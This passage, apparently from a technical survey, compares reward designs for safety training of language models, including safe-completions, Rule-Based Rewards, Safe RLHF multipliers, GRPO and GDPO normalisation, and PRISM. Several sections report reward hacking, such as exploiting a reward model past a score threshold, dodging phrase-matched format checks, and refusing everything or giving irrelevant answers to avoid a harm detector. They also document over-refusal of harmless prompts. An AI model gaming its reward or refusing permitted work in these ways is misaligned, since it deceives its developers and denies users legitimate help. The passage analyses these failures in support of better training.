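Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training using two models that otherwise had the same architecture, pretraining data and training recipe. They drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, sampled four answers to each, and had a reasoning model grade them. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, average helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes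 from the scale itself, on which plain refusals get the lowest mark and answers earn credit for the safety advice and alternatives that the new reward encourages.

Human ratings are better evidence because the reviewers applied their own standards rather than OpenAI's policy. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, and rated the rest as ties. They also preferred the safe-completion model's answers when asked to weigh safety and helpfulness together.

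The remaining failures were milder. The safe-completion model had a third fewer answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe, and an automatic grader also found that its unsafe answers were less severe on average. Multiplying the reward by a graded safety score should have this effect, because a severe violation earns nothing, while a borderline answer such as the one in the table earns 0.54, over five times as much as a bare refusal. The same incentive could produce more small violations. Yuan and colleagues found slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests in the illicit category, and they think these additional failures were probably mild.

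The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement comes from multiplying the scores, because other things changed too. The supervised fine-tuning examples were different, and the new reward also scored the answer instead of the decision to refuse, graded violations by severity, and gave credit for indirect helpfulness. OpenAI had also revised its policy on illicit requests to allow general information that it had previously prohibited, which may have contributed. A direct test would replace h·s with a weighted sum of the same two scores and keep everything else the same.

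The paper's comparison of o3 with GPT-5 Thinking doesn't fill this gap, because the models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. On biology prompts with potential for serious misuse, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

### Sums with many terms

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a summary for general readers, presents the method as the next step after Rule-Based Rewards, which the company developed for GPT-4. That earlier design is a sum. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, add a set of weighted features to the score of an ordinary helpfulness reward model:

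r = R + Σ wᵢφᵢ

For most of the features φᵢ, a grader model estimates the probability that a simple statement about the answer is true, such as that it contains a short apology, criticises the user or complies with the request. Which features are desirable depends on the request. Under the rules, the model should refuse criminal advice briefly, refuse sympathetically when someone asks about methods of self-harm, and answer normally when a safe question merely mentions a dangerous subject. The same refusal can therefore gain reward on one prompt and lose it on another, which a single harm penalty cannot achieve.

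Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to data before any reinforcement learning took place. For each of about 6,700 prompts, they generated four answers of known quality. A prompt that called for refusal might have one perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with forbidden content. They then chose the weights that minimise a hinge loss, averaged over pairs of answers:

loss = max(0, 1 + r(worse) − r(better))

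The loss for a pair is zero only if the better answer scores at least 1 higher than the other. Minimising the loss does for thousands of pairs what the inequalities for λ did for four answers in the car example, and it takes a few minutes on a laptop. Developers can also use the same data to count how often the combined reward ranks a worse answer above the ideal one. This check takes little compute, and anyone can run it on a composite reward before starting an expensive training run.

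Human reviewers judged the resulting models. The F1 in the table combines the two percentages to its left, so it isn't comparable with detectors' F1 scores.

| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

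The lead over the helpfulness-only model, which had no safety training, looks small, partly because the test had 283 safe requests and only 70 that called for a firm refusal. The difference was larger on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Llama Guard, which played no part in the reward, judged 86% of the helpfulness-only model's answers safe, compared with 95% for the model trained with Rule-Based Rewards and 99% for the one trained on human safety data. The Rule-Based Rewards model was therefore less safe than the one trained on human safety data, but it made far fewer needless refusals.

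Mu and colleagues also set the weights by hand, in equal steps from +1 for an ideal answer to −1 for forbidden content. Models trained with these weights generally refused more safe requests than models trained with fitted weights, although multiplying the hand-set weights by ten brought safety up to the level of the human-data model with far fewer refusals than that model. Policies trained with larger, more accurate graders also refused fewer safe requests. The largest grader judged 94% of the individual statements correctly, and the smallest 44%.

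A sum can also start from a checkable answer. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions with

r = 1.0·C − 0.5·P₁ − 0.3·P₂

The penalised behaviour was cheating on the required format, not harm. C is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. P₁ penalises a model for stating its choice in the reasoning section without any reasoning, and P₂ penalises it for writing too much before that section begins.

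The weights favour correctness over avoiding the penalty. P₁ is a similarity score of at most 1, so a correct answer that triggers it still earns at least 0.5, more than an honest wrong answer. This suits a breach of format, but avoiding harm usually matters more than correctness. The definition of C also leaves out a correct answer in the wrong format, the case that would test the balance between correctness and penalty. Writing out the reward for every combination, as in the car example, exposes such gaps.

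The results were mixed. The penalties lowered the violation rate of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters from 23% to 5% on questions like those in training and from 45% to 20% on questions from another source. Its accuracy rose from 34% to 40% on the first set and stayed at 19% on the second. A Llama model of the same size improved slightly on the first set, but on the second its accuracy fell from 20% to 15% and its violation rate rose from 32% to 36%. With 1,000 training examples and 200 test questions per source, small differences may be noise.

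Tarek and Beheshti measured violations with the same kind of phrase matching they used in the penalty, so a model that had learned to reveal its choice in unusual words would have appeared to improve.

A single safety score works less well when the model acts as an agent over many steps. An agent that follows a malicious instruction and stops just before entering a password may end in the same state as one that refused at once. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, therefore had a judge model compare pairs of complete attempts at the same task and choose the safer and more appropriate one. Each of the four attempts per task could win up to three comparisons, and its reward was its number of wins, plus up to 2 for correct format, minus a penalty for length.

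This design leaves the trade-off between safety and usefulness to the judge. It halved the harm score of a Qwen model on AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks, from 0.18 to 0.09. On Microsoft's Phi-4, which had been overcautious, it cut refusals of harmless tasks from 43% to 19% but raised the harm score from 0.06 to 0.09. Wins only compare attempts with each other, so the least bad of four unsafe attempts still receives the full 3 points.

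### Floors and switches

A floor makes safety a condition for earning any reward for helpfulness. Its main defect is that everything below the threshold looks equally bad. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a softer version that subtracts a large multiple of the shortfall:

r = h − λ·max(0, τ − s)

With τ = 0.8 and λ = 5, the borderline answer in the car example would earn −0.1 and the full instructions −3, so the more harmful answer still scores lower, and safe answers are not penalised.

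*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained its chat models with separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, using one of the two scores for each answer. Meta tagged prompts that might provoke unsafe answers. An answer received its safety score if its prompt was tagged or if that score was below 0.15, and its helpfulness score otherwise. Meta then applied the logit function, log(r/(1 − r)), which stretches scores near 0 and 1. It rescaled the results to a standard mean and spread to keep training stable and balance the reward with the KL penalty.

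The 0.15 threshold was lenient. On Meta's safety test, 89% of the answers that scored below it were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. If it missed a similar share on untagged prompts, almost half the unsafe answers there would have been rewarded only for helpfulness.

The switch also makes the reward jump at the safety threshold. On an untagged prompt, an answer with h = 0.9 gets a reward of 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, but 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16. After the logit, these rewards become −1.8 and +2.2. A tiny change in wording that lifts the safety score past the threshold would thus raise the reward more than almost any real improvement. On tagged prompts the helpfulness score has no effect, so training favours useful safe answers over bare refusals only if the safety model happens to score them higher.

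When one objective is much easier to satisfy than the other, making its reward conditional on meeting the harder one can still work better than reducing its weight. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The models learned to stay within the limit long before they learned to answer correctly. Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. On a set of competition problems, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%.

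Harmlessness is often the easy objective in safety training, because any refusal achieves it. By analogy, the reward should give credit for safety only when an answer is also useful. A safety floor instead gives credit for usefulness only when the answer is safe. Multiplying the two scores makes the credit for each rise with the other, which may be part of the method's appeal. However, the experiments by Liu and colleagues did not involve harmful output.

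### Keeping the two scores on a common scale

The penalty weight λ has a clear meaning only if the correctness score and the harm score h both have fixed limits. If both scores lie between 0 and 1, any λ above 1 guarantees that a fully unsafe answer earns less than every fully safe one. Raw scores from a reward model have no such limits. A harmful answer with a raw helpfulness score of 6 would still score 4 after a penalty of 2, and so rank above a harmless answer with a score of 3.

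Very high scores are also less trustworthy. In experiments with PPO, Fu and colleagues found that several models began to exploit the reward model once its score passed a threshold of about 6, after which the score kept rising while the answers got worse. They recommend a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off:

r = σ(R − R₀)

where R is the raw score of the answer and R₀ is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. The result lies between 0 and 1 and has a natural meaning: it is the probability, according to the reward model, that people would prefer the answer to the reference.

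Fu and colleagues tested this on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with helpfulness data. After one pass through the data, the model trained on the bounded reward had a length-adjusted win rate of 71% against the original model. The model trained on the raw score won 0.1%. The model trained on the log-sigmoid reward of Wang and colleagues, which has an upper limit but no lower one, won 48%.

These figures describe the end of training. When Fu and colleagues picked the best saved version from each run, all three methods scored between 69% and 72%. Bounding the reward therefore did not produce a better model, but it gave the developer much more time to stop training before the model got worse. The benefit may be smaller under GRPO, where Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking even with raw scores.

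In a composite reward, the developer should bound each score, for example with a sigmoid, before adding them together. Applying the sigmoid to the sum instead would not change how the answers rank, so a harmful answer that ranked first would still rank first. The drawback of bounding the harm score is that severe and very severe violations receive almost the same penalty beyond a certain point.

GRPO adds another problem because it rescales the combined reward within each group. In a group of two answers where one is useless and harmful, the other gets the same advantage whether it is useful but harmful or useful and harmless, because it is the better of the two in both cases. Liu and colleagues avoid this by computing a separate advantage for each reward and then adding them, so an answer that is better on both counts gets twice the advantage as one that is better on only one. On tool use,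 their method raised a small Qwen model's average accuracy from 30.2% under GRPO to 32.8%.

Later papers apply similar methods to harm. *GD²PO* (2026) reports a higher overall average for helpfulness and harmlessness on both models it tested. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) computes separate advantages, with safety as the primary objective and helpfulness as the auxiliary one. One reason for such work is that a fixed weight can fail under GRPO even when it looks cautious. A theoretical analysis in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) finds no single conservative weight that is safe in every case.

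However, separate advantages can bring back the problem of tiny differences in a detector's probabilities, which have little effect in an ordinary sum when the answers differ in helpfulness. Suppose four harmless answers have helpfulness scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and safety scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98. An ordinary sum with λ = 1 ranks the most helpful answer first. With separate advantages, that answer gets +1.34 for helpfulness but −1.73 for safety, so training makes it less likely. Using a yes-or-no verdict instead of the detector's probability again prevents this.

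## Setting the weight of the penalty

If the penalty weight λ is too low, harmful answers still get the highest reward, and if it is too high, refusing gets more reward than trying to answer. A developer can estimate both limits before training starts, and sometimes no value of λ satisfies both estimates.

### The range of usable weights

Suppose that on some kind of prompt a harmless attempt earns an average task reward of 0.3, a harmful answer earns 0.8 and a refusal earns 0. The detector has catch rate c and false-alarm rate f, and it never flags a refusal. After the penalty, the average rewards are

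- harmless attempt: 0.3 − fλ
- harmful answer: 0.8 − cλ
- refusal: 0

A harmless attempt earns more than a harmful answer if λ > 0.5/(c − f), and more than a refusal if λ < 0.3/f. For both to hold when c = 0.8 and f = 0.05, λ must lie between about 0.67 and 6. This range is wide enough that a developer could pick 2 without much worry.

With f = 0.4, λ would have to exceed 1.25 to deter harm and stay below 0.75 to avoid refusal, which is impossible.

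| False-alarm rate | λ | Harmless attempt | Harmful answer | Refusal | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0 | harmful answer |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0 | harmless attempt |
| 0.05 | 7 | −0.05 | −4.80 | 0 | refusal |
| 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | harmful answer |
| 0.40 | 0.9 | −0.06 | 0.08 | 0 | harmful answer |
| 0.40 | 2 | −0.50 | −0.80 | 0 | refusal |

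With the worse detector, raising λ moves the policy straight from harmful answers to refusals. A usable weight exists only if the ratio of the false-alarm rate to the catch rate, f/c, is smaller than the ratio of the two task rewards, here 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. At a catch rate of 0.8, the false-alarm rate has to be below 0.3. If the task rewards stay the same, only a better detector can make a usable weight possible.

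The range also differs between prompts, while λ is usually the same for all of them. On mathematics problems that the model solves 2% of the time, a false-alarm rate of 0.05 puts the upper limit at 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. A weight of 2 would therefore make refusing the best choice on these problems, which the model still has to learn. The lower limit can also move during training. It rises from 0.67 to 2 if the policy adapts and the catch rate drops from 0.8 to 0.3.

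### Letting a limit set the weight

Instead of choosing λ, a developer can choose how much harm to tolerate and let the training software adjust λ until the policy complies. Dai and colleagues brought this method to language models in *Safe RLHF*. With a helpfulness score R and the harm score C from their cost model, they solved

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ b

where b is the limit. They would have preferred to limit the cost of every single answer, but settled for the average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the stricter condition.

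The standard tool for such problems is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that turns the limit into a penalty. The policy maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] − b), which is the basic objective with a cost in place of the detector's verdict. Between policy updates, the software changes λ according to

ln λ_new = ln λ + αλ(C̄ − b)

where C̄ is a moving average of recent costs and α sets the step size. The multiplier rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls when it is below. The table follows five updates with the settings that Dai and colleagues used in their last round of training (b = −3, α = 0.04, starting value λ = 1) and invented costs.

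| Update | Average cost | Excess over limit | λ before | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 1.000 | 1.083 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.083 | 1.156 |
| 3 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 1.156 | 1.183 |
| 4 | −4.0 | −1.0 | 1.183 | 1.128 |
| 5 | −5.0 | −2.0 | 1.128 | 1.031 |

Because λ also appears on the right-hand side of the rule, a large multiplier changes much faster than a small one. With a constant excess of 2, λ rises from 1 to above 2 in seven updates, but takes more than a hundred to rise from 0.1 to 1. If the multiplier has fallen during a long safe period, it will rise slowly when harmful answers return.

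In 2023, three rounds of fine-tuning Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, reduced the share of its answers that crowdworkers judged harmful from 53.08% to 2.45%. They also rated the answers as more helpful. Not all of this improvement is due to the multiplier, because each round also used new preference data and the later rounds added new attack prompts.

Dai and colleagues compared an adaptive multiplier with fixed penalty weights (λ) of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The lowest two and highest three weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. As judged by GPT-4, weights of 1 and 2 did better overall but still worse than the adaptive multiplier.

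The method replaces the weight λ with a limit b as the value to choose. Dai and colleagues lowered b from 0 to −3 after the first round. A limit is easier to discuss than a weight, especially if it is a share of answers, because a product manager can understand "at most 2% flagged" but not "λ = 1.7".

However, a policy that maximises reward will give harmful answers as often as the limit allows. In the example with a false-alarm rate of 0.05, suppose the developer allows 10% of answers to be flagged. A policy that made only harmless attempts would have 5% of its answers flagged and an average task reward of 0.30. The best policy within the limit gives harmful answers about 7% of the time, which raises the flagged share to the 10% limit and the average task reward to 0.33. The multiplier settles at 0.67, the lower end of the usable range, where harmless and harmful answers have the same expected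 reward after the penalty.

A multiplier also cannot compensate for a bad detector. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4 and the same 10% limit, the best policy answers harmfully one time in eight and otherwise refuses.

### A safety test and a fixed penalty

Two later methods address the lack of guarantees in *Safe RLHF*. In June 2025, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a test that the trained model must pass. They set some prompts aside and train on the others under a deliberately strict limit, adding a margin for uncertainty to the average cost. Then they compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost for the prompts they set aside:

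U = mean excess + t · s/√m

Here s is the standard deviation of the m measured costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If U is above zero, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model, and the developer may have to keep the old one.

For example, suppose the average cost is 0.2 below the limit, with a standard deviation of 2. At 95% confidence, 400 answers give U = −0.2 + 0.165 = −0.035, so the model passes. With only 100 answers, U is +0.13 and the same model fails. Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and report that it produced safe models with high probability.

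"Safe" here refers to the average score from the cost model, so the guarantee depends on that model's accuracy. The cost model was trained on comparisons alone, without the safe/unsafe labels used in *Safe RLHF*, so a limit at zero does not reliably separate harmless answers from harmful ones. A developer who adopts the test should use a cost model trained on such labels.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, gave up the adaptive multiplier in October 2025. Their complaint is that its guarantees hold only on average over the training run. The multiplier and the policy may keep overshooting in turn, and the version that the developer saves at the end may come from a moment when harm was above the limit. They use a fixed penalty that applies only to the excess:

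maximise E[R] − λ · max(0, E[C] − b)

Pandit and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, any penalty weight λ of at least R_max/ε ensures that the best policy's average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a permitted excess of 0.05, that means λ ≥ 20. This is a worst-case figure, and in the example with the 10% limit, any λ above 0.67 would be enough. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate fixed weight without calculating R_max.

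A high weight is also less dangerous here than in an ordinary sum, because false alarms add no penalty as long as the average stays below the limit. The upper bound of 6 therefore no longer applies. But if false alarms alone push the average above the limit, the policy still has to refuse.

Human evaluators preferred the resulting model's answers in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The fixed penalty may not be the reason, because Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained on safe/unsafe labels. They argue that comparisons can outweigh the labels, since five answers to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, and that this can push the cost of a harmless answer above zero. In one of their examples, the *Safe RLHF* cost model scored advice to call a locksmith as unsafe. Dai and colleagues, by contrast, had found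 that a plain safety classifier reduced harm much less than their combined model. The two teams used different data and classifiers, so the disagreement is unresolved.

### Why an average can hide severe harm

All these methods limit the average cost, and Pandit and colleagues state that theirs does not protect individual answers. Suppose 95 of 100 answers have a cost of −2 and the other five have a cost of +30. The average is −0.4, so the policy satisfies a limit of zero although one answer in twenty is extremely harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation", because very safe answers offset unsafe ones. Once the average meets the limit, training gives the policy no incentive to remove the remaining harm.

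Setting negative costs to zero before averaging fixes this part of the problem. The average in the example then becomes 1.5, well above the limit. Yes-or-no verdicts can't offset each other either, but they treat an insult and a recipe for nerve gas as equally bad, so a limit of 1% flagged answers allows one of either in every hundred.

Conditional value at risk, a measure of rare large losses used in finance, is the average over only the worst cases. In the example, it is 30 for the worst 5% of answers. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) applies the measure to simulated navigation and locomotion tasks, and shows that a policy can meet a limit on average cost while a small fraction of its episodes far exceed it. The tasks did not involve language, but the calculation is the same for a language model's answers.

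*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the full range of harm scores for the answers of the language model being trained with those of a reference model. It sorts each model's scores from mildest to worst and compares them rank by rank. The training constraint requires the total improvement to reach a set amount, and the developer can give the worst ranks more weight. The resulting models were more harmless than those trained with *Safe RLHF*, including on attack prompts from a benchmark outside the training data, and about as helpful.

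The total counts only ranks where the trained model improved, so without extra weight on the worst ranks, a large improvement in mild answers could satisfy the constraint while the most harmful answers got worse. A simpler precaution is to set separate limits for different kinds of harm, such as 2% for rudeness and 0.01% for help with weapons. But verifying a very low limit requires a very large sample, and each limit needs its own multiplier, which causes problems under GRPO.

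### How GRPO distorts the weight

So far, λ has had the meaning that the formula suggests. Under GRPO it often does not, because the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation. Take a group in which every answer is correct, so that all have the same task reward R:

rᵢ = R − λDᵢ

mean(r) = R − λD̄

std(r) = λσ_D

where D̄ and σ_D are the mean and standard deviation of the detector's verdicts. The advantage is

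Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r) = −λ(Dᵢ − D̄) / (λσ_D) = −(Dᵢ − D̄)/σ_D

and λ has cancelled. If the detector flags one of eight correct answers, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, whether λ is 0.01 or 100. The same happens when all eight are wrong. Lowering the weight therefore does nothing to protect a harmless answer from a false alarm on a prompt that the model always gets right.

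Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, demonstrated the cancellation with a small bonus unrelated to harm. Language-model agents working on simulated household tasks received extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. In groups where every attempt failed, differences in the bonus dominated the advantage. Wang varied the bonus's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, but the largest advantages stayed between 7 and 9, with no trend. In all three runs, the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly and completing 0% or 1% of their tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance returned to that of agents trained without the bonus.

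In groups that contain both right and wrong answers, λ does have an effect, but part of that effect is unwanted. Suppose four of eight answers are correct and the detector flags one of those four.

| λ | Correct, flagged | Correct, not flagged | Wrong, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 10 | −2.62 | +0.56 | +0.24 |
| 100 | −2.65 | +0.40 | +0.36 |

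Raising λ from 1 to 10 makes the push against the flagged answer about three times as strong, and raising it further hardly adds to that. The difference in advantage between right and wrong answers shrinks from 2.07 to 0.32, and wrong answers get a positive advantage because they score higher than the flagged one. A developer who raises the weight as a precaution may therefore mainly be slowing down the learning of correct answers.

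Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the general rule. Let Z_R and Z_D be the task reward and the verdict after each has been rescaled within the group to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The advantage is then

A = (σ_R/σ_S) · Z_R − (λσ_D/σ_S) · Z_D

where σ_R is the standard deviation of the task reward and σ_S that of the composite reward. Since σ_S depends on λ, a change in one multiplier also changes the weight on correctness and on every other constraint. Girgis and colleagues remove this coupling by rescaling each part first and applying the multipliers afterwards.

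Both versions were tested on a driving benchmark, where a 3-billion-parameter model had to plan routes without colliding, driving the wrong way or leaving the drivable area. With the ordinary composite reward, the multiplier for leaving the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but the model never reached the target. With separate rescaling, the model improved within about 1,000 steps. Separate rescaling also gave a higher overall driving score, at 0.774 compared with 0.743 on real scenes and 0.516 compared with 0.436 on harder synthetic ones.

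In a simpler grid-world test, the agent was allowed to step on lava in 1% of cases. Its violations rose to that rate with separate rescaling, while the ordinary composite reward kept them close to zero. Girgis and colleagues count the result with separate rescaling as a success because the policy uses its allowance, but a developer concerned about harmful output might well prefer the result with the composite reward.

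### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia published in January 2026, uses the same separate rescaling with fixed weights. For a task reward and a harm penalty, it computes

Aᵢ = Z_R,i − λZ_D,i

and then rescales the result over the whole training batch. This restores the effect of λ when all answers in a group are equally correct. Z_R is then zero for each of them, and the flagged answer among eight gets −2.65λ before the final rescaling. As that step uses the same factor for every prompt, a small λ now gives such groups a small influence.

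Rescaling the rewards separately also preserves differences that are lost when they are summed first. With λ = 1, a correct but harmful answer and a wrong but harmless one both earn a composite reward of 0, so GRPO treats them the same. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that this holds for any combination of scores with the same total. They found that separate rescaling also improved results with continuous scores, which in their case measured the quality of image captions.

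On AIME, a competition mathematics test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to solve problems within 4,000 tokens. Its accuracy fell from 29.8% to 23.1% after training with GRPO, but only to 29.4% with GDPO, which also led to fewer overlong answers (6.5% compared with 10.8%). In a programming experiment with three rewards, the models trained with each method passed 65.6% of the tests on one benchmark, but the GDPO model's code crashed or failed to compile less often (2.5% compared with 3.9%). These experiments penalised length and bugs, so they provide only indirect evidence about penalising harmful output.

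Skipping the division by the standard deviation, as Wang did, is simpler than GDPO but less reliable. When Liu and colleagues tried it on tool use, the model learned to choose tools but scored 0% on the required output format. The format reward ranged from 0 to 1 and the reward for correct tool calls from −3 to 3, so the larger reward may have outweighed the smaller. A developer who skips the division should therefore put the task reward and the penalty on comparable scales first.

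GDPO also changes the meaning of λ. In a group of eight answers, a flagged answer loses 2.65λ if the detector flags no others, but only λ if it flags four in total. The range from 0.67 to 6 in the opening example does not apply to GDPO, because that example used the same penalty for every flag.

*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of simulated caregivers, points out that GDPO can reinforce harmful answers. Suppose only one of eight answers is correct, and the detector flags that answer and three wrong ones. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, the correct but harmful answer gets an advantage of 2.65 − 1 = +1.65, and λ has to exceed 2.65 before training discourages it. With GRPO on an ordinary sum of the two rewards, the threshold is 1.75.

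*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning runs, lists four attempts with variants of GDPO, none of which beat the existing method. It attributes the plain version's failure to normalising each of five rewards separately, which diluted the signal for correctness. One variant crashed or was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the comparison is not clean. Still, the report's advice to grant secondary rewards only for correct answers agrees with what Liu and colleagues found for length. This advice needs care with a harm penalty, because a penalty that applied only to correct answers would leave wrong but harmful ones unpunished.

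In July 2026, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, raised a more basic objection. GDPO still adds the advantages before it updates the model, so helpfulness and safety continue to pull the same weights in different directions. Their method, PRISM, trains a separate policy for each reward and one more that imitates failures of any kind. All of them share one language model and differ in a short learned prefix. To generate a token, PRISM combines their scores for each candidate token:

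z = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ − γz₋

Here z₁ and z₂ come from the helpfulness and safety policies, z₋ comes from the failure policy, and the developer can change the weights α₁, α₂ and γ after training.

Liang and colleagues tested helpfulness against safety, which most studies of normalisation have not done. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on general instructions and scored it on three sets of prompts.

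| Method | General instructions: useful / harmless | HH-RLHF: useful / harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF: useful / harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, sum | 3.03 / 3.49 | 3.03 / 4.03 | 4.79 / 6.34 |
| GRPO, product | 3.02 / 3.48 | 3.02 / 4.03 | 4.79 / 6.34 |
| GDPO | 2.95 / 3.44 | 3.03 / 4.02 | 4.79 / 6.33 |
| PRISM | 3.17 / 3.65 | 3.14 / 4.15 | 4.86 / 6.36 |

PRISM scores highest on every set, though only barely on the last. Sum, product and GDPO score almost the same, which suggests that the choice between them matters less than the papers on each imply, at least with a small model and continuous scores from reward models. On science questions, PRISM's lead over the best alternative shrank from 17.8 points with the weakest starting model to 0.6 with the strongest.

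This approach requires more computation. With two rewards, every token requires three evaluations of the model, although they can run in parallel. Adjustable reward weights let a developer correct a poor balance without retraining, but if the model's parameters are public, a user can also adjust the reward weights to make the model less safe.

### A tuning procedure

All of these methods still require comparing several settings. The most dependable way to choose λ is a sweep, a series of training runs that differ only in the weight, and the arithmetic above helps limit the number of runs.

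1. Measure the catch rate and the false-alarm rate on labelled answers from the starting model, along with the average task rewards of its harmless and harmful answers. Calculate the range for each important kind of prompt. If it is empty, improve the detector before spending anything on training.

2. Choose five to seven weights, including zero, spaced by a constant factor rather than a constant difference. Most should lie inside the range. For GDPO, whose weights have no comparable range, start with something like 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4.

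3. Record how many groups have identical task rewards. Under GRPO, λ has no effect in those groups, so if they are the majority, the runs may look alike. A flat result can also mean that one reward is much easier than the other, as with the length reward of Liu and colleagues, whose weight had a clear effect only at 0.25 until they made the reward conditional on correctness.

4. Judge the saved versions of each run with a held-out detector and a sample of human labels. Measure correctness, the share of harmful answers and the severity of the worst ones, and count refusals separately.

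5. Plot harm against correctness, and discard every run that another run beats on one measure without losing on the other. The remaining runs form the frontier. Choose from it with a limit on harm that was fixed before the sweep.

Suppose a sweep produces these results on 2,000 answers per run:

| λ | Harmful answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 71% |
| 0.7 | 3.1% | 71% |
| 1.5 | 1.2% | 70% |
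| 3 | 0.9% | 66% |
| 6 | 1.0% | 58% |

The run with λ = 0.7 beats the one without a penalty, and λ = 3 beats λ = 6, so the frontier consists of 0.7, 1.5 and 3. If the limit is 1.5% harmful answers, the measured rate of 1.2% at λ = 1.5 is below it, but that is only 24 of 2,000 answers, and the upper 95% confidence bound is about 1.6%. With 10,000 answers and the same rate, the bound would be about 1.4%, and the run would pass. Moving from λ = 1.5 to λ = 3 removes only six harmful answers, too few to justify losing four points of correctness. Before settling on 1.5, the developer should repeat that run with another random seed and measure the detector's catch rate again on the final model's answers.

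## Preventing blanket refusal and measuring the cost to correctness

A model that refuses every request will hardly ever trigger a harm detector, and a stock refusal is much easier to learn than safe, useful answers tailored to each request. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, saw this when they trained a small model on harmful prompts alone, with a safety score as the reward. The reward soon levelled off, the answers became much shorter, and the model started refusing harmless requests as well. A model could also avoid triggering the detector by giving an empty or irrelevant answer, such as replying that cocktails are sweet when asked how to make a Molotov cocktail.

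Over-refusal, or declining requests the model could have answered harmlessly, spreads because an update on one prompt also changes the model's behaviour on similar prompts. Training a model to refuse "how do I kill my neighbour" makes it more likely to refuse "how do I kill a Python process". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measured this influence during safety fine-tuning and found it particularly strong between toxic prompts and harmless prompts that look toxic. The trained models refused more than 20% of these harmless prompts.

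A safety score cannot measure blanket refusal. Harm benchmarks consist mostly of harmful prompts, where any refusal counts as a success, so a program that printed "I can't help with that" for every input would score 100%.

### Qwen3Guard as a reward

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* contains an unusually clear example. In October 2025, the Qwen Team trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that can answer with written reasoning (thinking mode) or without it (non-thinking mode), using two different rewards. Both use the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard as the detector, and both check the reasoning as well as the answer. The guard-only reward is

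r = 1 if Qwen3Guard labels both parts "safe", otherwise 0

so "controversial" text earns nothing. The hybrid reward adds a helpfulness score H from a separate reward model, WorldPM-Helpsteer2, and relies on Qwen3Guard's ability to recognise refusals:

- unsafe reasoning or answer: r = min(−10, H)
- refusal: r = min(−5, H)
- anything else: r = H

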